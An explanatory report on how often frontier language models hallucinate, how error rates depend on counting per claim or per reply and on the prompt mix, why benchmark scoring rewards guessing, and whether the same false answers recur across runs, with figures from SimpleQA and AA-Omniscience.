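# How often frontier language models hallucinate, and whether the same hallucinations recur

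## What is being counted, and what it means for a hallucination to recur

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next, based on patterns in a very large body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Their replies are fluent, but some contain false statements in the same assured tone as the true ones, such as a wrong date, a court case that never took place, or a software feature that does not exist. Researchers and journalists call these statements hallucinations.

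It is disputed whether frontier models, the most capable current models, hallucinate far less than once in a hundred, and whether anyone can reproduce a given hallucination on demand by asking the same version of the model the same question. Public claims that hallucinations are rare tend not to include a number. For example, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told CNBC that "AI became super useful, no longer hallucinating". The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang claims AI no longer hallucinates, apparently hallucinating himself* calls this false, though it allows that Huang may have meant that errors are now too rare to notice much. "Rare" and "one in a hundred" have no definite meaning until someone specifies what is being counted and which prompts the models are answering.

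### The standard of truth

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. This definition excludes abstentions, in which the model declines to answer or says it does not know. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue for that exclusion because a reply that admits doubt, unlike a confident false one, gives the reader a reason to check it. Many papers do not make this distinction. Among the text-based papers they reviewed with "hallucination" in the title, published at five major venues between 2021 and 2025, only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work.

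Whether a claim is "false or unsupported" depends on what it is checked against. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, give the example of a user who supplies a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, then asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, which is correct about the world but contradicts the passage. Liu and colleagues conclude that every test of hallucination has to specify what counts as true, how much of that the model can see, and which source takes priority when two conflict. The evaluator then splits the reply into claims, marks each one true, false or unknown, and counts the reply as a hallucination if any claim is false.

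The mark "unknown" affects which claims count as hallucinations. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a hypothetical news article reporting that the FDA, the US drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary saying that the FDA rejected the vaccine contains an intrinsic hallucination, because it contradicts the article. A summary adding that China started testing a COVID-19 vaccine contains an extrinsic hallucination, because the article neither supports nor refutes the addition, though it may well be true. Under the scheme of Liu and colleagues, a claim that the evaluator cannot check does not automatically count against the model, but it does under any definition that includes unsupported statements.

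A reply can also match its source and still be wrong about the world. In December 2024 Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, described a sequel to the film *Encanto* that did not exist. The programmer Simon Willison, who keeps a running record of such cases in *36 posts tagged “hallucinations”*, traced the details to a fan-fiction wiki. Some readers objected to the word "hallucination" here because the model had faithfully summarised the page Google's system gave it. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts a distinction that would support those readers: judging factuality requires an outside authority on what is true, while a test for hallucination can check only whether the reply matches the evidence the model was supposed to use.

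Tests divide the same way. In a grounded test, the model receives documents or finds them by search, and the evaluator checks the answer against them. In a closed-book test, the model answers from what it learned in training, and the evaluator checks whether the answer is true. A model's low score on one kind of test is weak evidence of how it would score on the other.

Some critics object to the word "hallucination". Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, prefers "shameless guesses", because training rewards a guess over an admission of ignorance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes that argument formally. Others prefer "confabulation", a clinical term for false memories that a patient reports without meaning to deceive, but researchers use it in two nearly opposite technical senses. *Detecting hallucinations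 in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses it for errors that change from one attempt to the next, while Kim and colleagues use it for errors that persist however one asks.

### The unit of counting

Evaluators can count hallucinations by claim, response, question or conversation. The claim-level rate is the share of factual claims that are false or unsupported. The response-level rate is the share of responses that contain at least one such claim. The two rates differ greatly when responses are long.

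If each claim has probability p of being false and errors are independent, a reply with n claims contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 1% of claims false and 20 claims per reply, that is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. A conversation of ten such replies would contain an error about 87% of the time. To keep the response-level rate below 1% for 20-claim replies, the model would have to get fewer than about one claim in 2,000 wrong.

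| Claims in a reply | Replies with an error, if 1% of claims are false | Replies with an error, if 0.1% of claims are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 2.0% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |

The simplifying assumption that errors are independent raises the response-level figure. Real errors probably cluster, since a model that has mixed up two people will tend to get the birthplace, employer and date of death wrong together. At 1% false claims and 20 claims per reply, replies contain 0.2 false claims on average. The share of replies with at least one false claim could then be anywhere from 1%, if every claim in a bad reply is false, to 20%, if each bad reply contains exactly one false claim. The 18% estimate is near the top of that range.

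OpenAI has published error rates per claim and per reply in a chart covering real ChatGPT traffic with web browsing switched on. For gpt-5-thinking, a reasoning model from 2025, 4.5% of claims were incorrect and 4.8% of replies had at least one major incorrect claim, with an average of 7.2 correct claims per reply. If errors were independent, roughly 29% of replies would have contained at least one. Part of the gap must arise because the reply figure counts only major errors, while the claim figure counts all errors. Some of the rest may arise because errors cluster in the same replies. For o3, an earlier OpenAI model, the two figures were 12.7% and 22.0%, so the ratio between them also varies by model.

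Whether GPT-5.2 errs less than 1% of the time depends on whether errors are counted per claim or per reply. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) introduced the model in December 2025. According to Aigazine, a news site summarising OpenAI's figures, 0.8% of the Thinking version's claims were incorrect, and 5.8% of its replies contained a major error.

The size of an improvement also depends on whether claims or replies are counted. On prompts where users had flagged factual errors, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* reports that the new model's individual claims are 33% less likely to be false than those of GPT-5.2, and its full replies are 18% less likely to contain any error. Cutting the errors in a reply from two to one lowers the claim-level error rate but not the response-level rate.

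Tests made of short questions with one right answer avoid the problem of length, but their error rates depend on which questions are counted in the denominator. If a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, declines 90 and gets 10 wrong, its overall wrong-answer rate is 10 out of 1,000, or 1%. Its conditional hallucination rate divides the same 10 wrong answers by the 100 questions it did not answer correctly, which gives 10%. The conditional rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it doesn't know the right one. This rate can be high even for a model that is rarely wrong, so reading it as the chance of a wrong answer can greatly overstate how often the model errs.

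### The mix of prompts

A hallucination rate is an average over a set of prompts that the evaluator chooses. Suppose a model errs on 0.1% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones. Its overall rate is about 1.1% if 5% of the questions are hard and about 2.1% if 10% are, even though the model is the same.

Some sets of prompts produce almost no errors in the best models. Germany's Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research (HZI) asked 57 models about 200 species names its researchers had invented. HZI's *Score Calculation* reports that frontier models gave moderate or extensive hallucinations on 0 to 0.5% of these prompts, and the weakest models on about 65%. When HZI also counted limited answers as partial hallucinations, the range across models became roughly 0.5% to 92%. The researcher Martin Monperrus (2026) tested 29 models on facts from his own biography and found no hallucinations from several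 of them, including the GPT-5 family and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some summarisation tests also give hallucination scores below 1%.

Each of these results covers a narrow kind of prompt, and the prompt sets are too small to strongly support the frequency claim. A model that makes no errors on 200 prompts could still have a true error rate of up to about 1.5% on prompts of that kind (the upper 95% confidence bound). Other sets are built from known failures, like the flagged prompts in OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2. An error rate on those would overstate how often the model errs in ordinary use, which may be why OpenAI gave only the relative improvement.

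One company's figures for the same model can disagree. Aigazine lists GPT-5 Thinking as hallucinating in 1.1% of claims and 7.3% of replies, while OpenAI's chart of production traffic gives 4.5% and 4.8%. Aigazine's rate per claim is about a quarter of the chart's, but its rate per reply is about one and a half times as high. Aigazine describes prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations, so the two sets of prompts were probably different. The grader, meaning the person or model that decides whether a reply contains a hallucination, may also have been different. The differences between the two pairs of figures therefore shouldn't be read as a trend.

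### How a model picks its words

Whether an error recurs depends on how the model produces text. A model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one, and the model repeats the calculation with that token added to the text. Astral Codex Ten gives the example "I went out with my friend Mr. ___". A surname must follow, but nothing in the sentence determines which one, so the best any model can do is favour common surnames such as Smith.

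The software usually picks by sampling, a weighted random draw. Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened, and the model assigns probabilities of 70% to 1932, 20% to 1933 and 10% to 1934. In a hundred fresh attempts, the answer will be 1932 about seventy times and another year about thirty times. Each draw also affects what comes after it. After writing "1933", the model may go on to describe an opening ceremony in 1933, because that continuation fits the text so far.

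Temperature controls how often the software draws less probable tokens. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the bridge probabilities unchanged, 0.5 changes them to about 91%, 7% and 2%, and 2 flattens them to about 52%, 28% and 20%. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token.

Lowering the temperature makes replies more repeatable, but not necessarily more accurate. At a temperature of zero, the model always answers 1932. This lowers the error rate from 30% to 0% if the bridge opened in 1932, but raises it from 80% to 100% if the bridge opened in 1933.

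A random seed is the number that starts the computer's sequence of pseudo-random draws. Using the same seed, settings, prompt and model should produce the same draws and therefore the same reply. Commercial services do not always let users fix the seed or the temperature. Even when they do, small numerical differences between computations can change the reply.

The last condition is the model version. A version is one fixed set of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine the probabilities. One product name can cover several versions. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 covers at least two models, Instant and Thinking, and a company can replace the model behind a chatbot without renaming the chatbot. If a hallucination from March is gone in June, the cause may be a new model, a new hidden instruction from the company, a web search that found a better page, or a different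 random draw.

### The per-prompt probability

The per-prompt probability is the chance that one model version, with fixed settings, hallucinates on a given prompt in a single run. A run is one independent reply in a fresh conversation. The overall response-level rate is the average of these probabilities over the chosen prompts, so very different sets of probabilities can give the same rate.

Suppose two models are given the same 1,000 prompts. The first hallucinates every time on 10 of them and never on the other 990, while the second hallucinates 1% of the time on every prompt. One run of the full set would find 10 errors in the first model and about 10 in the second, a rate of about 1% for both. On a second run, the first model would fail on the same 10 prompts, but the second would fail on about 10 that are nearly all new, because each prompt that failed before has only a 1% chance of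 failing again. After 100 runs, the first model would still have 10 bad prompts, and the second would have failed at least once on about 630. Only the first model's errors can be reliably reproduced, so an engineer could list them and fix them one by one.

If we pick one error at random from a single pass and run its prompt again, the chance of another error is the sum of the squared per-prompt error probabilities divided by the sum of those probabilities. This chance is 100% for the first model and 1% for the second. It is 50% for a third model that fails half the time on 20 prompts and never on the rest, although its overall error rate is also 1%. So we can't work out how often errors recur from the overall error rate, even if we know that rate exactly.

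Intermediate cases occur. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, sometimes gave the right variant of the KRAS protein and sometimes the wrong one, under identical instructions. The chance of reproducing such an error depends on how many times a person tries. If the error has a 50% chance of appearing in each run, five runs give a more than 95% chance of seeing it at least once, but if it has a 1% chance, reaching 95% takes 299 runs. Calling an error reproducible on demand should therefore mean that it appears in most runs, which a single screenshot does not show.

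The definition requires a fresh conversation because asking again in the same one creates a new prompt, with its own per-prompt probability. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten reported that asking again after an obvious mistake usually gets the right answer and an apology, but the model is then responding to text that includes its first answer and often a complaint about it.

### Four strengths of recurrence

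People who say that a hallucination "came back" may mean any of four things, and they call for increasingly strong evidence.

The weakest sense of recurrence is that the model makes some error again on the same prompt. For example, if the bridge opened in 1932, a model might answer 1933 today and 1934 tomorrow. Farquhar and colleagues report a case from Llama 2, a model from 2023. When asked what the protein STARD10 does (it carries lipids), the model linked it to a growth-signalling pathway in one attempt, to the cell's internal skeleton in another, and to the cell division that makes eggs and sperm in a third. The question reliably produced a false answer, but nobody could have predicted which one. A hallucination whose content shifts in this way, or which appears in only some runs, is a variable error.

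In a stronger kind of recurrence, the model repeats the same false statement, answering 1933 today and 1933 again tomorrow. When most runs of the same prompt give the same false answer, the hallucination is a stable error. The claim about reproducing a hallucination on demand requires this level of stability. The case of SoundSlice, a sheet-music service, looks like an example of recurrence. Willison recounts that in 2025 its founder, Adrian Holovaty, noticed users trying to import a text form of guitar notation that the service could not read. ChatGPT had been telling people that it could, and Holovaty ended up building the feature. ChatGPT clearly gave the false statement to more than one person, but we don't know how many others asked and got a correct answer, how the questions were worded, or which model versions replied. The episode therefore shows that the hallucination recurred, but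 not how likely it was.

Recurrence is stronger still when the model repeats the same false statement after the question is reworded. A user might ask in what year traffic first crossed the bridge, and again get 1933. Kim and colleagues base their classification on a related test, in which they ask a question many ways and look for any correct answer. Their test differs in two ways. One correct answer under any wording or setting removes an error from their persistent category, even if every other attempt failed. An error can also stay in that category while its content changes, because they check only whether the answers are wrong, not whether they are wrong in the same way.

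The last kind of recurrence is when another model makes the same false statement. If models from two companies both answer 1933, the cause is probably not an accident of one draw or one set of weights. A widespread misconception in the writing that both models learned from would explain it. A shared habit of guessing would too. Alexander remarks that Thomas Edison is a fair bet for any "who invented" question in American history, and two models that both fall back on Edison will agree without having learned a specific false claim. Models are also more likely to agree when there are few plausible answers, as with years or famous names, than when they invent the full title of a book. Even if two models make the same mistake on one phrasing of a question, both could answer correctly when it is reworded.

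## What theory predicts about frequency and recurrence

The most developed theory of why language models hallucinate comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (September 2025), by Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology. *Nature* published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, produces falsehoods even when all of the training text is true. They say later training could remove most of these falsehoods, but the usual tests of models reward guessing.

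### From writing text to judging it

Pretraining produces a base model, which developers then adjust in post-training to make it helpful and accurate. Kalai and colleagues study the base model by comparing writing with the seemingly easier task of judging whether a given text is valid.

Take all the plausible texts of some kind, such as statements of people's birthdays, and divide them into valid texts, V, and errors, E. "I don't know" counts as valid. Then make up a test in which half the items are valid texts, in the proportions found in the training data, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can act as the judge, because it assigns a probability to every text. A text passes as valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The simplest form of the result is:

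err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the chance that a text the model writes is an error.
- m is the share of test items that the model misjudges.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. Each person has one correct birthday and 364 incorrect ones.
- δ is a measure of miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model's own texts have probabilities above the threshold and how often the training texts do.

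The proof deals separately with texts above and below the threshold. Each error above it makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates that error with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. Below the threshold, the judge's mistakes are valid texts that it rejects. Suppose these make up 30% of the training text, and so 15% of the test. If the model is calibrated, about 30% of its output also falls below the threshold. Valid texts there account for at most |V|/|E| of all output, since each has a probability of 1/|E| or less, so the rest of that 30% must be errors.

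Pretraining tends to make δ small. If δ were large, scaling the probabilities of all texts above the threshold up or down would improve the model's predictions, and training would normally have made this easy improvement already.

### Facts that appear only once

The expected number of errors therefore depends on how hard it is to tell valid texts from errors. A good model rarely misjudges spelling because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays are arbitrary. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives another example, the publication of *The Shining* in 1977. No rule implies that year, so a model has to learn it from mentions in the training data.

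If a person's birthday never appears in the training data, a judge can do no better than a coin flip on statements about it. So m is at least half the share of questions that concern such people, and doubling it gives back the whole share. The remaining problem is to estimate how much the data left out. Kalai and colleagues use a method due to Alan Turing: the share of examples that occur exactly once approximates the chance that the next example will be new. With probability of at least 99%, this gives:

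err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and s, the singleton rate, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the data, divided by N. The 2 is the number of valid replies to each question, the right date and "I don't know". For birthdays |E| is 364, so that term subtracts about half a percentage point. The next term accounts for random variation in which examples the data contain. It subtracts about 1.5 points with 100 million examples but about 90 points with 10,000, so the bound is useless for small datasets. If the singleton rate is 20% and N is 100 million, a perfectly calibrated base model should err on at least about 18% of questions. Kalai and colleagues round this to 20%.

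The 20% is a share of training examples, not of people. Suppose 1,000 mentions of birthdays cover 200 people once each and 50 celebrities 16 times each. The singleton rate is 20%, although 80% of the people are singletons. The model may have memorised the birthdays of the people mentioned once, so the predicted errors need not be about them. Their number only indicates how many other people are missing from the data. The bound applies to questions in the same mix as the training data, so a test entirely about obscure people could produce far more errors.

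Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can have an error rate no higher than roughly the singleton rate. The theory therefore sets no fixed minimum error rate. National capitals appear many times in the training data, so their singleton rate is near zero and a calibrated model could make almost no errors about them. But actual models can have much higher error rates than the theory requires. Books and articles usually get several mentions online, yet invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks may store titles less reliably than a database would.

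Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on models whose training data they controlled. They trained very simple models, which choose each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records. As the share of facts that appeared once (the singleton rate) rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. It stayed below the singleton rate, which the bound allows because miscalibration also rose. In further experiments, which included fine-tuned language models, they repeated as little as 5% of the training examples to make the models overconfident about familiar facts, which cut hallucinations by up to 40%. The results support the predicted trade-off between calibration and hallucination, but they don't establish the rate for any frontier model.

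### Abstention and the claim that hallucination is inevitable

The bound applies to calibrated base models, but people mostly use post-trained ones. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered from a fixed database of questions and answers, used a calculator for arithmetic, and said "I don't know" to everything else. Their bound implies that such a program must be badly calibrated as a predictor of text, but this wouldn't matter to its users. Post-training can likewise teach a model to abstain far more often than people do in its training data.

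For simple questions, the error rate is roughly the share of questions the model can't answer, times the share of those on which it guesses, times the chance that a guess is wrong. If a model can't answer 10% of questions and guesses on half of those, and its guesses are nearly always wrong, its error rate is about 5%. If it guesses on only one in twenty of those, the rate is about 0.5%. Both rates are consistent with the theory, so we can't use it to determine whether frontier models answer fewer than 1% of simple questions wrongly.

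Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no model can avoid hallucinating. They prove this for a formal world in which every question has one correct answer. They list all the models in some computable set and all possible questions. They then define the correct answer to the first question to differ from the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second question to differ from the second model's, and so on. Every model in the set is therefore wrong about at least one question, and a variant of the construction makes each model wrong about infinitely many.

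The proof shows that the models would fail for some set of truths. It doesn't show that the truth about birthdays or drug doses is like that, or that people often ask the questions on which the models fail. An infinite set of prompts can have a tiny total probability. For example, a model that failed on every prompt longer than a million words would fail on infinitely many prompts, but hardly any user would notice. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove that enough good training data and a suitable algorithm can bring the probability of hallucination arbitrarily close to zero, even where the result of Xu and colleagues holds. This is possible in principle, but current models may not have enough good training data.

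Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, shows that a program may have to leave answerable questions unanswered to avoid errors. The theorem is that no computer program can correctly answer "yes" to every statement that a standard formal theory of arithmetic can prove and "no" to every statement the theory can refute, even if the program may abstain on everything else. Imamura notes that the theorem gives no estimate of how often real models hallucinate.

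*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, under certain conditions, a model's answer carries more confidence than the model's components justify. Such an answer may still be correct, as the paper acknowledges, so the result is narrower than the title suggests.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess when they could abstain because of how tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore has an expected score of p, so even a random guess at someone's birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

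If a wrong answer loses L points, the expected score of a guess that is correct with probability p is p − (1 − p)L. Guessing then has a higher expected score than abstaining only when p is greater than L/(1 + L).

| Chance that the guess is right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
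| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Guess if the chance is above | 0% | 50% | 75% | 90% |

(The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3, as in the *Nature* version.)

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea. Kalai and colleagues propose adding the scoring rule to the question, which they call an open rubric. A model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. They want developers to change the main benchmarks this way because a separate hallucination test has little influence alongside many accuracy tests that reward guessing.

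In their case study, they examine whether different scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple safeguard. The model answers a question twice and judges whether its two answers agree. It gives the first answer if they do and abstains otherwise. They tried this on four models with the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark. Each cell below gives the average score without the safeguard, then with it.

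| Model | Rule not stated, no penalty | Rule not stated, penalty of 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

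The safeguard lowered all four models' ordinary accuracy, although it also reduced their errors. When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every score. Part of that difference comes from a change in procedure. When the stated penalty was zero, the models had no reason to abstain, so the researchers had them pick the better of their two answers instead. When there was a penalty, the safeguard also gave better scores even if the question didn't mention it. Stating the rule also helped without the safeguard, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

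Developers can resist the incentive to guess. In the SimpleQA results reported in the *Nature* version, GPT-5-mini was less accurate than the older o4-mini (16.0% against 20.6%) but gave far fewer wrong answers (20.8% against 76.8%). OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy.

### What this implies for recurrence

Kalai and colleagues don't present a theory of recurrence, so most of what follows is inferred from their argument. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) describes a calibrated model that memorises every answer in its training data and, when asked about a fact it has never seen, picks at random from all the possible answers. It would get an unseen birthday wrong 364 times out of 365, but a second run would repeat the first run's wrong date only once in 365 times. Repeats become more common when there are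 fewer possible answers. For example, a random guess between "yes" and "no" matches the previous guess half the time.

Real models don't have to spread their guesses evenly, but calibration limits how lopsided they can be. If a model is calibrated at every level of probability, the answers it gives in 90% of runs are right about 90% of the time. Some errors can recur that consistently, but they should be a small minority of the answers that do. Anything that disturbs calibration, such as a temperature of zero, could add more recurring errors. Reasoning before answering also seems to narrow the range of errors. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched a reasoning mode on and off while keeping the weights fixed. In all ten comparisons, across 74,944 samples, two independent wrong answers were more likely to match when reasoning was on.

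Other causes should directly produce errors that recur. Kalai and colleagues note that base models can copy falsehoods from their training data. If 80% of the passages on a topic repeat a myth, a calibrated model should repeat it in roughly 80% of runs, although post-training reduces common misconceptions. A systematic fault in how a model processes text should also produce recurring errors. Farquhar and colleagues trace consistent errors to false training data or systematic failures of reasoning.

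Kim and colleagues describe a cause of hallucination that depends on how a question is worded. People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark often answer "two", though they know it was Noah's ark. Similarly, associations in a prompt can lead a model to give a wrong answer even though it answers an equivalent question correctly. Such an error might recur under one wording and disappear under another.

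The repeated trials in the 2025 paper fit these predictions only loosely. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. These answers look like scattered guesses, though three runs are too few to show whether the model favours some dates. They also asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. DeepSeek-V3 was wrong in all ten independent trials, answering two in some and three in others, probably because it receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and counted correctly, so even an error that recurs in every run of one model can be absent from a closely related one.

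The SimpleQA case study provides a larger but indirect check. A model's wrong-answer rate is its score with no penalty minus its score with a penalty of 1. When the question didn't state the rule, the safeguard cut this rate from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 44% to 14% for GPT-5 and from 47% to 15% for Grok 4. About a third of these models' errors therefore remained, meaning that a second run gave an answer the model judged to be the same. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rate fell only from 30% to 20%, so about two thirds remained.

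Claude had already abstained on about a third of the questions before the safeguard, while the other three abstained on 7% or fewer. One explanation is that learning to abstain first removes guesses that vary between attempts, because disagreement among a model's possible answers is a usable sign that it lacks the answer. The remaining errors would then mostly be ones that recur. One model is weak evidence for this, but if the pattern holds for other models, hallucinations should become easier to reproduce as they become rarer.

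## Tests of what models recall without help

Closed-book tests measure how many questions a model can't answer from memory and how often it guesses on those. Most consist of short factual questions with one right answer each, and the evaluator marks each reply as right, wrong or an abstention.

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, was for a time the best-known test of this kind. Its human writers looked for questions that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, sometimes got wrong. OpenAI's comparison of o4-mini with its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, shows the same pattern as the figures in *Nature*. The older model gave wrong answers to 75% of the questions and abstained on 1%, while the newer one gave wrong answers to 26% and abstained on 52%. Their conditional hallucination rates were therefore 99% and 33%. Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate model in the case study by Kalai and colleagues,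 gave wrong answers to more than a quarter of the questions, so greater knowledge did not bring the error rate close to 1% either.

### How AA-Omniscience works

The most detailed figures for current models come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test launched in November 2025 by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. A program based on GPT-5 took facts from authoritative academic and industry sources and turned them into 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. It then revised or dropped questions that were ambiguous, too easy or too similar to others. For example, it narrowed a question about remoteness of damage in contract law to a 2020 Privy Council case, because many court cases deal with that subject. It dropped a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last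 modified, because the answer shows familiarity with a web page rather than with Python.

Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert in the field could answer, and they tried each one on models from many companies to make sure the final set was hard enough. For one question, the model must give the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place.

The instructions tell the model to reply with only the answer, or to make clear that it doesn't know, because admitting this is better than giving a wrong answer. Few ordinary users give such instructions, so the test probably produces more abstentions than the same questions would in normal conversation.

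Another model grades the replies. For the coke question, 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and an admission of uncertainty counts as not attempted. A reply that admits ignorance and then suggests two possible names also counts as not attempted, which fits the definition of a hallucination as something the model presents as fact. Other grading is stricter, so some answers that count as hallucinations are only imprecise. For example, one question asks which version of NumPy, a software library, first accepted a certain input, and the grader's instructions mark "1.5" as incorrect because the full answer is "1.5.0".

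From the numbers of correct answers (c), partially correct answers (p), incorrect answers (i) and abstentions (a), Jackson and colleagues calculate two main results:

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

conditional hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The index, which Artificial Analysis now calls the net score, runs from −100 to 100. A model scores zero if it is wrong as often as it is right, or if it never answers. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero at launch, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but their conditional rates were 81% and 64%. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%.

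The evaluators ask each question only once. To justify this, Jackson and colleagues ran the test ten times on a sample of models and found that the standard deviation of the index was below 0.005, presumably on a scale where a perfect score is 1. This is indirect evidence that whether a model knows a given answer seems to be fairly fixed. A question that a model gets right half the time and wrong half the time adds a variance of 1 to the total score. If each repetition used all 6,000 questions, a standard deviation of 0.005 allows an average variance of only 6,000 × 0.005², or 0.15, per question, so at most about 15% of the questions could be of this kind. By the same calculation, up to about 60% could switch between wrong answers and abstentions. The repeated runs also don't show whether a model that is wrong twice gives the same wrong answer.

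### From conditional rates to overall rates

Artificial Analysis publishes the conditional rate under the name "hallucination rate". Converting it to an overall rate requires the model's accuracy:

overall wrong-answer rate = conditional hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

In June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 had a conditional rate of 36% and an accuracy of 47%. It gave wrong answers to 36% of the 53% of questions that it didn't get right, or about 19% of all questions. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, had a lower conditional rate, 28%, but an accuracy of only 25%, so it gave wrong answers to 28% of the other 75%, or about 21% of all questions. GLM-5.2 abstained more often on questions it didn't get right, but there were so many more of these that it gave more wrong answers overall.

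In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced AA-Omniscience v1.1, a revised test with 3,000 questions, according to the company's published methodology. The company removed the 600 questions it had made public and those that had become too easy, corrected others that were ambiguous or contained errors, and added new ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna grades the answers. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

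The table below combines scores from two Artificial Analysis sources, the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The words in brackets are effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it answers. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.

| Model | Right | Conditional hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions | Net score |
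|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 57% | about 12% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | about 4.5% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | about 17% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | about 2% | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, but about 12% of its answers are wrong, far above the 1% mark. Gemini 4 Argon comes much closer, at about 2%, by leaving about half of the questions unanswered or only partly answered. Argon gave about 60 wrong answers on the 3,000 questions. Chance alone would move its rate by only about half a percentage point either way, so its rate on questions like these is very probably above 1%.

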